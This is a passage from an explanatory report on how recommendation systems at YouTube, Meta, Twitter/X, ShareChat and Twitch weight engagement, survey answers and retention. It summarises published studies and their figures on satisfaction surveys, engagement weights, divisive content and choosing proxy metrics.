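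These accounts are now dated, and YouTube has not published its current formula. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) still concerns a YouTube ranking model of this general kind. YouTube's *Recommendations* page lists viewing behavior, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys among the system's inputs, and a YouTube help page gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of two goals. Beaupré, also of YouTube, told an interviewer that the company wants to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. Alves said YouTube seeks long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back to YouTube", which makes satisfaction partly a means to retention.

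### From a 2% response rate to a score for every video

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied a large, unnamed Google recommendation platform where users answered about 2% of the surveys they saw. To rank every item for every user, the company has to predict the missing answers, so it trains a model on the answers it has. The model uses features such as the user's favorite topics, the item's popularity and the time of day. The ranking system then uses the predicted ratings alongside its predictions of engagement.

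However, the researchers found that more satisfied viewers were more likely to answer the survey, so a model trained on the raw answers will overestimate satisfaction. Suppose 500 of 1,000 viewers liked a video, and 3% of those viewers and 1% of the rest answer. The company gets 15 favorable answers and 5 unfavorable ones, so the video appears to have satisfied 75% of viewers instead of 50%.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability that that kind of viewer would respond. The 15 favorable answers then count as 15/0.03 = 500 viewers and the 5 unfavorable ones as 5/0.01 = 500, which restores the true figure of 50%. But the company never learns whether a viewer who didn't answer was satisfied, so it must estimate the response probability from observed features. If those features don't distinguish satisfied viewers from dissatisfied ones, the model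 assigns everyone a probability of 2%, and the weighted estimate is still 75%.

Christakopoulou and colleagues built one network with two outputs, the rating and the probability of a response. Because non-responses far outnumbered responses, they trained the second output on equal numbers of each and then rescaled its predictions to the true rate. They also capped the weights so that a few answers from people who rarely respond could not dominate training. The cap reduces noise but leaves some of the bias.

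The correction reduced prediction error for users who were unlikely to respond, without increasing it for the others. This error could be measured only for people who did respond, since nobody else had given a rating. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall, with the largest drop among the users who responded least. It rose slightly in the group with the highest response rates (2.6% to 4.8%).

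### Counting engagement only when satisfaction is likely

A later Google system used predicted satisfaction to weight each instance of engagement. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) first analyzed more than two million interactions with survey answers. People who gave higher ratings typically finished more of the item. But ratings still varied widely among people who had finished the same share, so the amount watched could not replace the survey answers.

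The recommender used reinforcement learning to pick candidates for a later ranking stage. Its reward was previously based on engagement alone. The new version multiplied that reward by the predicted probability that the user would give the item four or five stars, and set the reward to zero if that probability was below 0.75.

The cutoff makes a large difference. Suppose the engagement reward is the number of minutes watched. With plain multiplication, ten minutes on a video with a satisfaction probability of 0.7 earns 7 points, while four minutes on a video with a probability of 0.9 earns 3.6. With the cutoff, the longer view earns nothing and the shorter one still earns 3.6. In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cutoff did both.

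Most of the survey answers were favorable, so a model could score well by always predicting satisfaction. To prevent this, the researchers gave ratings of one to three stars extra weight in training and corrected the resulting probabilities afterwards. They also found that the user's history and situation alone predicted the answers as well as all the item's features did, and that combining the two worked better still. User information may predict the answers so well because some people rate nearly everything generously. Knowing this about a person helps predict their answers but doesn't help choose between two videos for them.

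The researchers tested the new version against the old one for over a month. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. The last three changes are good evidence because the satisfaction model had not used likes, dislikes or dismissals as inputs or training targets.

The headline metric is weaker evidence because it relies on a second model's estimates of satisfaction. By that measure, "satisfied engagement" rose by 0.23% and its unsatisfying counterpart fell by 0.93%. The second model had different inputs and a different design from the one in the reward, but it also predicted survey answers, so a bias in how people answer could affect both models. Christakopoulou and colleagues give no figures for total watch time or return visits, so it is unclear how much engagement fell, if at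 all.

### Interest surveys in Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a related system for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Its User True Interest Survey model predicts how viewers would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The app shows this question in a random share of viewing sessions each day, and Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response.

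Meta had previously used rules of thumb to infer interests from behavior, but when it checked these against the survey, only 48.3% of the matches they identified were real. The new model is a small layer on top of the main ranking model. It takes that model's predictions of user behavior, adds some features of its own, and is trained on the survey answers to turn them into a probability of satisfaction. In effect, the survey answers determine how much each behavior counts, which Facebook's staff decided by hand in 2018. Staff still control the larger value formula that uses this probability. A high probability gives a video a modest boost, and a low one demotes it. Meta also uses the model at an earlier stage to find candidates that fit a viewer's interests.

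The share of predicted matches that were real rose to 63.2%, and the share of real matches the system found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

Here engagement and survey results improved together, whereas Facebook's strict "bad for the world" demotion had reduced visits. The difference may come from the survey questions. People tend to watch videos that match their interests, so predicting those interests better should raise engagement. Better predictions can keep the system from showing someone many clips on a subject just because they once watched a popular one. They do much less to limit videos that people find interesting but would be better off without.

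### Asking viewers whether they will return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed people on an unnamed Meta platform. Right after a video, they asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They put two other questions to separate samples: the interest question from Reels, and "Was this video worth your time?" Each question drew between 59,000 and 76,000 answers from 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

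In preliminary interviews with eight people, seven could reliably tell the new question from the other two. Averaged by type of content, answers to the new question still correlated with answers about whether a video was worth the time (0.63) and answers about interests (0.58). The new question was closer to "worth your time" for videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, and closer to interests for celebrity and fashion videos.

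A viewer's actions, such as liking or sharing the video, gave little information about their survey answer. Bakhshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey adds something new. But random answers would also have little relation to engagement, so a better test is whether the survey answers predict anything.

The researchers used it to predict who would return the next day, which they defined as watching more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model already included people's activity over the previous 28 days and the same day, and their reactions to the video. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

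| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With "will return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With "matches interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning brought a statistically significant improvement. For people with little history, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

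This does not show that the videos caused people to return. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video, and will probably be back the next day. The answer then reflects a habit, which is the same whichever video the ranking shows that person. To test whether the signal helps in choosing videos, the researchers had to change the ranking.

The researchers trained a simple model to predict how any user would answer the survey about any video, leaving out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate. If the predicted probability p of a favorable answer was above 0.76, the video's score went up by a fixed amount α. If p was below 0.38, the score went down by β × (0.38 − p), so the penalty grew as p fell. If p was between the two thresholds, the score didn't change. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80%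 of the favorable predictions were correct, but accepted 60% for the unfavorable ones.

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra sessions in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. This effect was far smaller than the five-point gain in predicting who would return. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36%, negative feedback by 1.527% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The published results include only statistically significant changes, so they may omit other measures that were tested.

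In a 2025 version of the paper, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a measure of longer-term intentions. In the 2026 version, they limit their claims to next-day return and the two weeks of the experiment, and acknowledge that these results do not establish longer-run value to users.

### Do surveys offset the bias of engagement?

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) aims to align a ranking with questionnaires because, it says, an answer "directly reflects the user's true satisfaction". But survey answers are biased too, so collecting enough of them is not the only difficulty. They offset the bias of engagement data only if their own bias is smaller or runs in the opposite direction.

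The best evidence that survey answers can help is the drop in dislikes and dismissals in Google's month-long test. The drop in complaints at Meta is harder to interpret because Bakhshi and colleagues' model also took indicators of negative feedback as inputs, which may account for some of the improvement.

The wording and timing of a survey question affect what it measures. A viewer could say that a video matched their interests but wasn't worth their time, or the reverse. Meta asked right after the video, which avoids errors of memory but captures a first impression, much as engagement does.

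People may also answer in a way that makes them look good, even to themselves. A viewer might rate a documentary above a gossip video despite enjoying the gossip more. This error would run opposite to the bias of engagement, so a little of it could improve a combined score, but a lot would fill the feed with videos that people admire but don't want to watch. Weighting for non-response can't correct it, because weighting changes only how much each person's answer counts. Neither the Google papers nor the Meta ones tested whether people answered candidly. In their interviews, Bakhshi and colleagues checked only whether people understood the question and how they arrived at an answer.

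Non-response can distort the experiments as well as the training data. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment does not remove this bias when answering is optional, because the two versions of a product may lead different people to answer. If a new ranking annoys some users enough that they stop responding, the average rating can rise while satisfaction falls. Higher ratings are more convincing when other measures, such as dismissals, also improve.

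Choosing a survey because it predicts retention creates a further problem. In the earlier notation, suppose return visits measure V + F + noise and a survey measures V + bF + noise. F is now something that brings people back without benefiting them, such as a cliffhanger that leads nowhere. If V, F and both noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1, the correlation between the survey and return visits is (1 + b)/√(3(2 + b²)). The last column below shows the bias left in an equal average of the two signals.

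| Survey's bias b | Correlation with return visits | Bias left in the average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

A company that picks the survey most correlated with return visits would choose the one with a bias of 2 and reject the one that would completely cancel the bias of return visits. It would even choose a survey that shares that bias over an unbiased one. By this reasoning, we can learn little about how well "worth your time" measures value from the fact that it did not improve predictions of next-day return.

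The interest question did not significantly improve predictions of retention, yet Meta reports that retention rose when Reels used it in ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues did not run an A/B test on either of the two alternative questions, so we don't know whether the question about returning would improve video rankings as well as predictions. They mention the risk of optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being, but report no measure of well-being from their experiment.

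## Twitter: ranking by engagement compared with ranking by what users say they want

Google and Meta judged their survey-based rankings mainly by ratings, complaints and how much people used the product. In February 2023, outside researchers asked Twitter users about outcomes those measures left out, including anger and hostility toward political opponents. About a month later, Twitter (renamed X that July) published its ranking weights.

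### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released its recommendation code on March 31, 2023 and published the ranking formula separately. No major social media platform had done this before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. As in X's later system, the score was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of user actions. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party guide to the code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of −74 for negative feedback, such as choosing "not interested in this tweet", and −369 for a report.

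Twitter's ranking gave a retweet the same weight as two likes, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered the same weight as 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The center says an ordinary reply had the weight of 27 retweets, twice the calculator's figure. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

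The negative weights were so large that a small chance of a negative reaction could cancel out much larger chances of engagement. The calculator's example is a user with a 20% chance of liking a tweet, a 10% chance of retweeting it, a 5% chance of replying and a 1% chance of replying and getting an answer from the author. Leaving clicks aside, these add 1.625 points. A 2% chance of negative feedback subtracts 1.48 points, nearly the whole total, and a 0.5% chance of a report would subtract 1.845, more than the whole total.

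But the weights do not show which tweets the ranking promoted. Twitter withheld the trained prediction models and the data used to train them to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system.

### X's weights in 2026

In January 2026 X published new code, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release did little to help outsiders understand how X works. The working weights followed on August 13, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

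The 2026 figures in this table come from two outside readings of X's code: the article *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| "Not interested", measured in likes | −148 | −86 | −79 |

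Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" by 29% but the weight on likes by 42%, so the penalty shrank relative to a like. Comparisons with 2023 are less reliable because the weights from that year applied to a different model's predictions.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that Twitter multiplies a report's weight of −234 by the chance that a particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. A chance of 1 in 10,000 subtracts 0.023 points, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like adds. The weight therefore does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some users concluded.

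X has also begun to give priority to posts from people who follow each other, as *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in July. It adds 15 points to the reply weight on their original posts, for a total of 20, based on the basic reply weight of 5 in place by August. Facebook's 2018 formula made a similar distinction.

In November, X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies no longer count toward a labeled post's score, although Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on.

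### How the audit compared two timelines

All these weights reward or penalize what people are likely to do. Economists call the preferences people show through their behavior *revealed preferences*, and those they express when asked *stated preferences*. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The final version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025.

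The researchers recruited participants between February 11 and 27, 2023 through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to do online tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They could take part once in each of four waves and earned $10 for each survey, which took about half an hour. After attention checks, the researchers had 1,730 completed surveys from 806 people.

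A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so the participant could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological timeline was the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow but not the ranking. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both timelines. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

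For every tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, sad and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". If they considered a tweet political, they rated its leaning and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. They then judged whether a left-leaning tweet was hostile to the right, or a right-leaning one to the left.

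### Angrier tweets, but hardly more satisfied users

The engagement ranking showed people angrier tweets than the chronological timeline did. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), the average rating of authors' anger was 0.55 in the engagement ranking and 0.35 in the chronological timeline. The difference is 0.47 standard deviations, based on how much participants' averages varied in the chronological timeline. Among political tweets, authors' anger was higher by 0.75 standard deviations and readers' own anger by 0.37.

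The share of tweets hostile to the author's political opponents rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. Readers' opinion of the other side worsened by 0.17 standard deviations, and their opinion of their own side improved slightly, by 0.08. The researchers also used GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets' content, and the results were broadly the same as with the readers' judgments.

Readers reported feeling happier with the engagement ranking, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

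Participants wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they wanted to see the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so on politics, people's behavior and their answers favored different timelines.

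### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers built a timeline from people's answers by re-sorting the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They later tried a variant that subtracted 0.5 from the score of any tweet hostile to its author's political opponents. The table compares all three rankings with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

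| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, minus 0.5 for hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

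Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility, and readers were happier. The large gain in the last row is expected because the ranking used that same answer to select tweets.

Milli and colleagues found the side effect when they split the political tweets by side. The new timeline had the highest share of tweets from the reader's own side and the lowest share from the other. Readers disliked attacks on their own side but were fairly tolerant of attacks on the other, so hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under the engagement ranking.

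Hostile tweets fell from 11.6% to 9.3% under the new ranking, so it would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had tracked only that total. They found the shift toward the reader's own side because they had also asked about each tweet's leaning, which neither a like nor a "yes" records.

The result also suggests that blending engagement with survey answers would not have solved the problem. A blend could reduce attacks on the reader's own side, because the two rankings differ there. But both rankings showed about the same share of attacks on the other side, so a blend would probably show a similar share. The researchers recommend balancing engagement and stated preferences, but they did not test a combined ranking.

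Adding a separate measure of hostility worked. With the 0.5-point penalty, attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political tweets, and the timeline no longer leaned further toward the reader's own side. People wanted to see the tweets just as much as before. The drop in hostility is weak evidence because the formula penalized hostility directly. Readers' opinion of the other side is a better check because it was not part of the formula. That opinion was slightly more favorable than with the chronological timeline.

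The penalty did not reduce satisfaction because of how the researchers scored the answers. A hostile tweet that a user wanted to see scored 0.5, still above any tweet the user was indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets with the same answer. The average answer in the stated-preference timeline was 0.89, so most of its ten tweets had a "yes" answer, and many tweets were tied before the penalty was applied.

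A platform would rank by predicted answers, which can take any value, so it would have few such ties. With the same penalty, a hostile tweet with a predicted answer of 0.8 would drop to 0.3 and fall below a calm one at 0.4. The platform would then have to decide how much satisfaction to give up for less hostility. Its predictions would also be much less accurate than the real answers the researchers used.

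### Limits of the audit

The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. If a platform searched its whole supply for polite tweets from the other side, people might welcome them, and ranking by stated preference would then favor their own side less. The re-sorting was also exploratory, whereas the researchers had preregistered the comparison between the engagement and chronological timelines.

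In the audit, 53% of participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey. Participants also rated twenty tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them, and some may have tired of rating.

The audit measured feelings right after each tweet, and these may not last. Facebook's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed found no measurable effect on polarization. But the audit could also understate the ranking's influence, because the ranking affects the chronological timeline too. Authors may learn to write what the ranking promotes, and users may follow accounts that it has shown them.

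### Later evidence on replies

A later study points to replies as one reason engagement diverges from what people say they value. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with participants' own values.

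People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts. The second correlation was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. The same ranking can therefore suit one group of users worse than another, which an average over all users would not show.

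The researchers then looked at what people did with posts over the next 24 hours.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but they also replied to posts to argue. In the 2023 formula a reply counted for as much as 27 likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the system then predicts more replies to such posts, and it shows people more of them.

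The evidence for the loop is thin. The data on individual actions covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The study was also observational, so it could not test whether a lower weight on replies would bring the feed closer to people's values. By August 2026 X had cut the basic weight of a reply from 27 likes to 10, but a bonus raised it to 40 for replies to a mutual follower's original posts. Replies between mutual followers may be arguments less often, but the study did not separate them from other replies.

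## Letting long-term retention decide the weights

A platform that records likes, replies, watch time and survey answers has to decide how much each should count. Facebook's staff set the weights by hand and then argued over them. Many platforms settle such arguments by choosing the weights that retain more users.

### Why retention is the arbiter

According to Cunningham, company leaders care most about how many people use the platform each day over the long run. Most publicly traded platforms report how many active users they have every quarter, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. Individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, but mainly because it is easier to measure.

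Platforms kept engagement in their ranking formulas because it raised retention. In experiments, feeds ranked by engagement typically have 1% to 9% more daily users over the long term than chronological feeds. YouTube's switch to watch time reduced clicks at first but raised retention in the long run.

Using retention also lets managers defend a change without judging whether any post is good or bad, because they can show that it brings more people back. Engineers often object that measuring quality is paternalistic, and companies fear taking sides in political disputes. In 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to refer only to users' preferences.

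Platforms make exceptions. They give up some retention, typically 0.1% or less, to show less nudity, abuse and hate speech, partly on principle and partly because such material causes trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press. They also accept a small loss of retention in an experiment in return for more likes and comments, because one person's comment gives other people a reason to return, which the experiment doesn't measure.

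### What staff from seven platforms agreed on

The workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarized had 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute. They spent eight hours revising a draft list of 20 propositions, and the organizers then looked for public evidence on each. The table lists the propositions most relevant to retention.

| Proposition | Public evidence |
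|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, compared with a chronological feed | Experiments at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which report time spent or posts seen |
| Giving weight to measures of quality often increases long-term retention | Long experiments at Facebook and YouTube, which report activity or watch time |
| Actions that take effort or show intent matter more for retention | YouTube's move to watch time |
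| Using survey answers in ranking helps retention | None that is clear |
| Explaining the ranking to users affects retention | No strong evidence |

Even the first proposition depends partly on the participants' own claims, because the public experiments did not measure retention. Those experiments also compared chronological feeds with complete ranking systems, which contain many terms besides engagement, so engagement may not explain all of the difference.

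Several platforms said that at least one of their models that predict survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though other models did not. Meta's later test of its survey question about returning adds some public evidence.

Participants said that some actions matter more, such as long comments, bookmarks and following an author. Facebook's 2018 scale also favored long comments, and it rewarded angry arguments. Giving an action more weight can have a serious side effect even if the action is a good sign of retention.

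The participants knew of no agreed way to find the weights that maximize retention. Comparing many sets of weights in A/B tests takes many users and a lot of time, so a platform can try only a few. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that also affect how often they return.

### Learning the weights from randomized users

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches at the social media company ShareChat. ShareChat ranks short videos by adding up weighted predictions of nine behaviors, such as liking, sharing and ending the session. Staff had previously searched for the weights whose score correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests.

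The researchers first gave 4.5 million users randomly drawn weights and recorded their behavior for three weeks. Because the weights were random, heavy users were no more likely than light users to get a high weight on sharing, which avoids the bias found in records of ordinary use.

They then estimated how any other set of weights would have performed. Almost nobody had received exactly that set, so they averaged the outcomes of all users, counting those with similar weights more heavily:

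estimated outcome = Σ k_i r_i / Σ k_i

Here r_i is the outcome for user i. The factor k_i is the probability density of that user's weights under a bell curve centered on the candidate weights, divided by their density under the distribution they were originally drawn from. A narrow curve gives a noisy estimate because it relies on few users, while a wide one mixes in results from quite different weights.

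The researchers chose the set of weights whose confidence interval had the highest lower end, because the highest estimate would often be high by chance. Suppose one set has an estimated gain of 2%, plus or minus 3 points, and another has an estimated gain of 1%, plus or minus 0.5 points. The lower ends are −1% and +0.5%, so the method picks the second set.

How staff randomize the weights also affects the estimates. If they draw each of eight weights uniformly from a range, only about 17% of users (0.8⁸) get all eight in the middle 80% of their ranges. The rest have at least one extreme weight, which leaves little data on modest changes. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing from a bell curve around the current weights instead.

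Retention was too noisy for this method. When the outcome was the number of retained users, the confidence interval for the learned weights included increases of up to 300%, which no ranking change could produce. The researchers therefore set the weights using a proxy for retention, a "learnt reward" that they had fitted to past A/B tests so that it would track the company's long-term goals and detect changes more reliably.

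They tested the learned weights for two weeks on two platforms. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change relative to the old weights.

| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Use of the app the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

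The learnt reward, a proxy for retention, rose on both platforms, but next-day use rose detectably only on platform B. Any gain on platform A was very small. Platform B had separate weights for each of its video feeds, which may explain the difference. The stated goal was long-term retention, but the tests measured whether people came back the next day.

### Fresh and delayed signals at Twitch

On Twitch, a live-streaming service, a viewer may watch a recommended channel several times over some weeks before following it or paying for a subscription. A system that treats everyone who doesn't follow at once as uninterested will mislabel many viewers, but waiting weeks to label them makes its data stale. Valuable actions are also rare. In one week of data from a million viewers, clicks were about 20 times as common as chatting and nearly 90 times as common as following.

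*Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores channels by a weighted sum of five predicted actions: watching for a short time, watching for a long time, chatting, following and spending money. For the last three, a recommendation counts as successful if the viewer takes the action on that channel within 14 days. This window yields about 12 times as many positive examples of chatting as counting only immediate actions does.

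A separate model predicts short viewing from immediate data, so the ranking can still respond to recent changes in taste. When the researchers trained a single model on all five actions, its accuracy in ranking channels by long viewing fell by more than 4%. They think the many short views outweighed the rarer actions.

The 14-day window gives Twitch a signal that is slower than a click but can still be attributed to a particular channel. Twitch doesn't train on returns to the site because it can't attribute them this way. Staff instead use the number of daily active viewers to judge A/B tests.

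The system also uses different weights for two groups of viewers. For new or infrequent viewers, it puts most of the weight on short viewing. For frequent viewers, who supply about four times as much training data, it gives more weight to long viewing, chatting, following and spending. Staff picked candidate weights using tests on past data and chose the final ones through repeated A/B tests. Gu and colleagues leave it to future work to learn the weights automatically.

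They tested the system in three 14-day stages, each against the winner of the previous stage. In the table, "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change | Daily viewers, all | Daily viewers, new or infrequent | Daily viewers, frequent | Revenue per user, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed signals added | +0.09% | +0.10% | +0.08% | +0.34% (n.s.) |
| Separate weights for each group | +0.03% (n.s.) | +0.15% | −0.01% (n.s.) | +0.23% (n.s.) |
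| One shared model for all but short viewing | +0.08% | +0.09% (n.s.) | +0.06% (n.s.) | −0.01% (n.s.) |

Delayed signals increased daily viewing in both groups, which is the clearest result. They also raised revenue per frequent viewer by 0.56%, but this is barely statistically significant and is one of nine comparisons in that test, so it could be chance. Separate weights helped the newer viewers but produced no detectable gain overall.

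The five actions include no complaints or survey answers. Gu and colleagues treat spending as a sign of a deeper bond between viewer and streamer, but a purchase adds just as much to the score if the viewer later regrets it.

### Why correlations across users mislead

ShareChat learnt its reward from past experiments, and Netflix and Google have published methods for choosing such proxies. It would be simpler to look for behaviors that are common among users who stay, but increasing those behaviors may not increase retention. Suppose light users react to one post a week and visit on two days, while heavy users react to ten and visit on six. Reactions then predict visits very well, but both may simply reflect how much a person likes the platform. If so, persuading light users to react more won't make them visit more.

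Experiments avoid this problem because random assignment puts similar shares of heavy users in both groups. In the invented example below, a platform has run four experiments and compares two possible proxies.

| Change tested | Reactions | Videos finished | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reaction button | +6% | 0% | 0% |
| More provocative posts | +4% | −2% | −0.2% |
| Better matching to interests | +1% | +3% | +0.3% |
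| Fewer repeated videos | −1% | +1% | +0.1% |

Across these experiments, the change in reactions has a correlation of −0.57 with the change in return visits, even though people who react more also visit more. The change in finished videos predicts the change in visits perfectly. A platform that relied on the correlation across users would launch the first two changes, although one has no effect on visits and the other reduces them.

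Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on experiments, gives a similar example. Users who like songs have 40% higher retention after 90 days, but enlarging the like button and adding prompts raises likes by 60% without changing retention. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes the same problem in real experiments, where a team raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved.

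### Removing user-level noise from past experiments

Comparing experiments doesn't remove the problem entirely. By chance, one group in an experiment will have slightly more heavy users than the other, and both its reactions and its visits will look higher. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show how large this error is. If each experiment splits n people evenly between two groups, then on average

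observed covariance = true covariance + (4/n) × covariance across users

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose the true covariance between a change's effects on clicks and on retention is −2, because clickbait drives people away, while the covariance between clicks and retention across users is 1 million. If each experiment splits a million people evenly between treatment and control, sampling noise adds 4 to the observed covariance, making it −2 + 4 = +2, so clickbait looks good for retention. With four million people, the observed covariance is −2 + 1 = −1, which has the right sign but is still off by 1. Adding more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

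The remedy is to estimate the covariance across users from the whole user base, where data is plentiful, and subtract the error. In 96 comparisons at Netflix, the slope relating a short-term metric to a long-term one was about 50% steeper in samples of one million people than in samples of 15 million. The correction removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance. But the researchers had no independent measure of the true value, so they used the corrected result from the full experiments as their benchmark.

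A proxy also captures only the effects that pass through it. If a change makes the app crash more often, people may leave even though the proxy looks good.

### How the size of an experiment changes the best proxy

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term metric. It equals

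ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, and both variances concern the proxy. The noise variance shrinks as the experiment grows.

Suppose proxy A has a ρ of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8, while proxy B has a ρ of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 1. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.35, so B is the better proxy. In an experiment ten times larger, their qualities are 0.67 and 0.48, so A is better. The best weights on a set of proxies therefore also depend on the size of the experiment. Finding them is the same mathematical problem as choosing investments that balance return against risk, and the solution puts little weight on a second proxy that mostly repeats the first.

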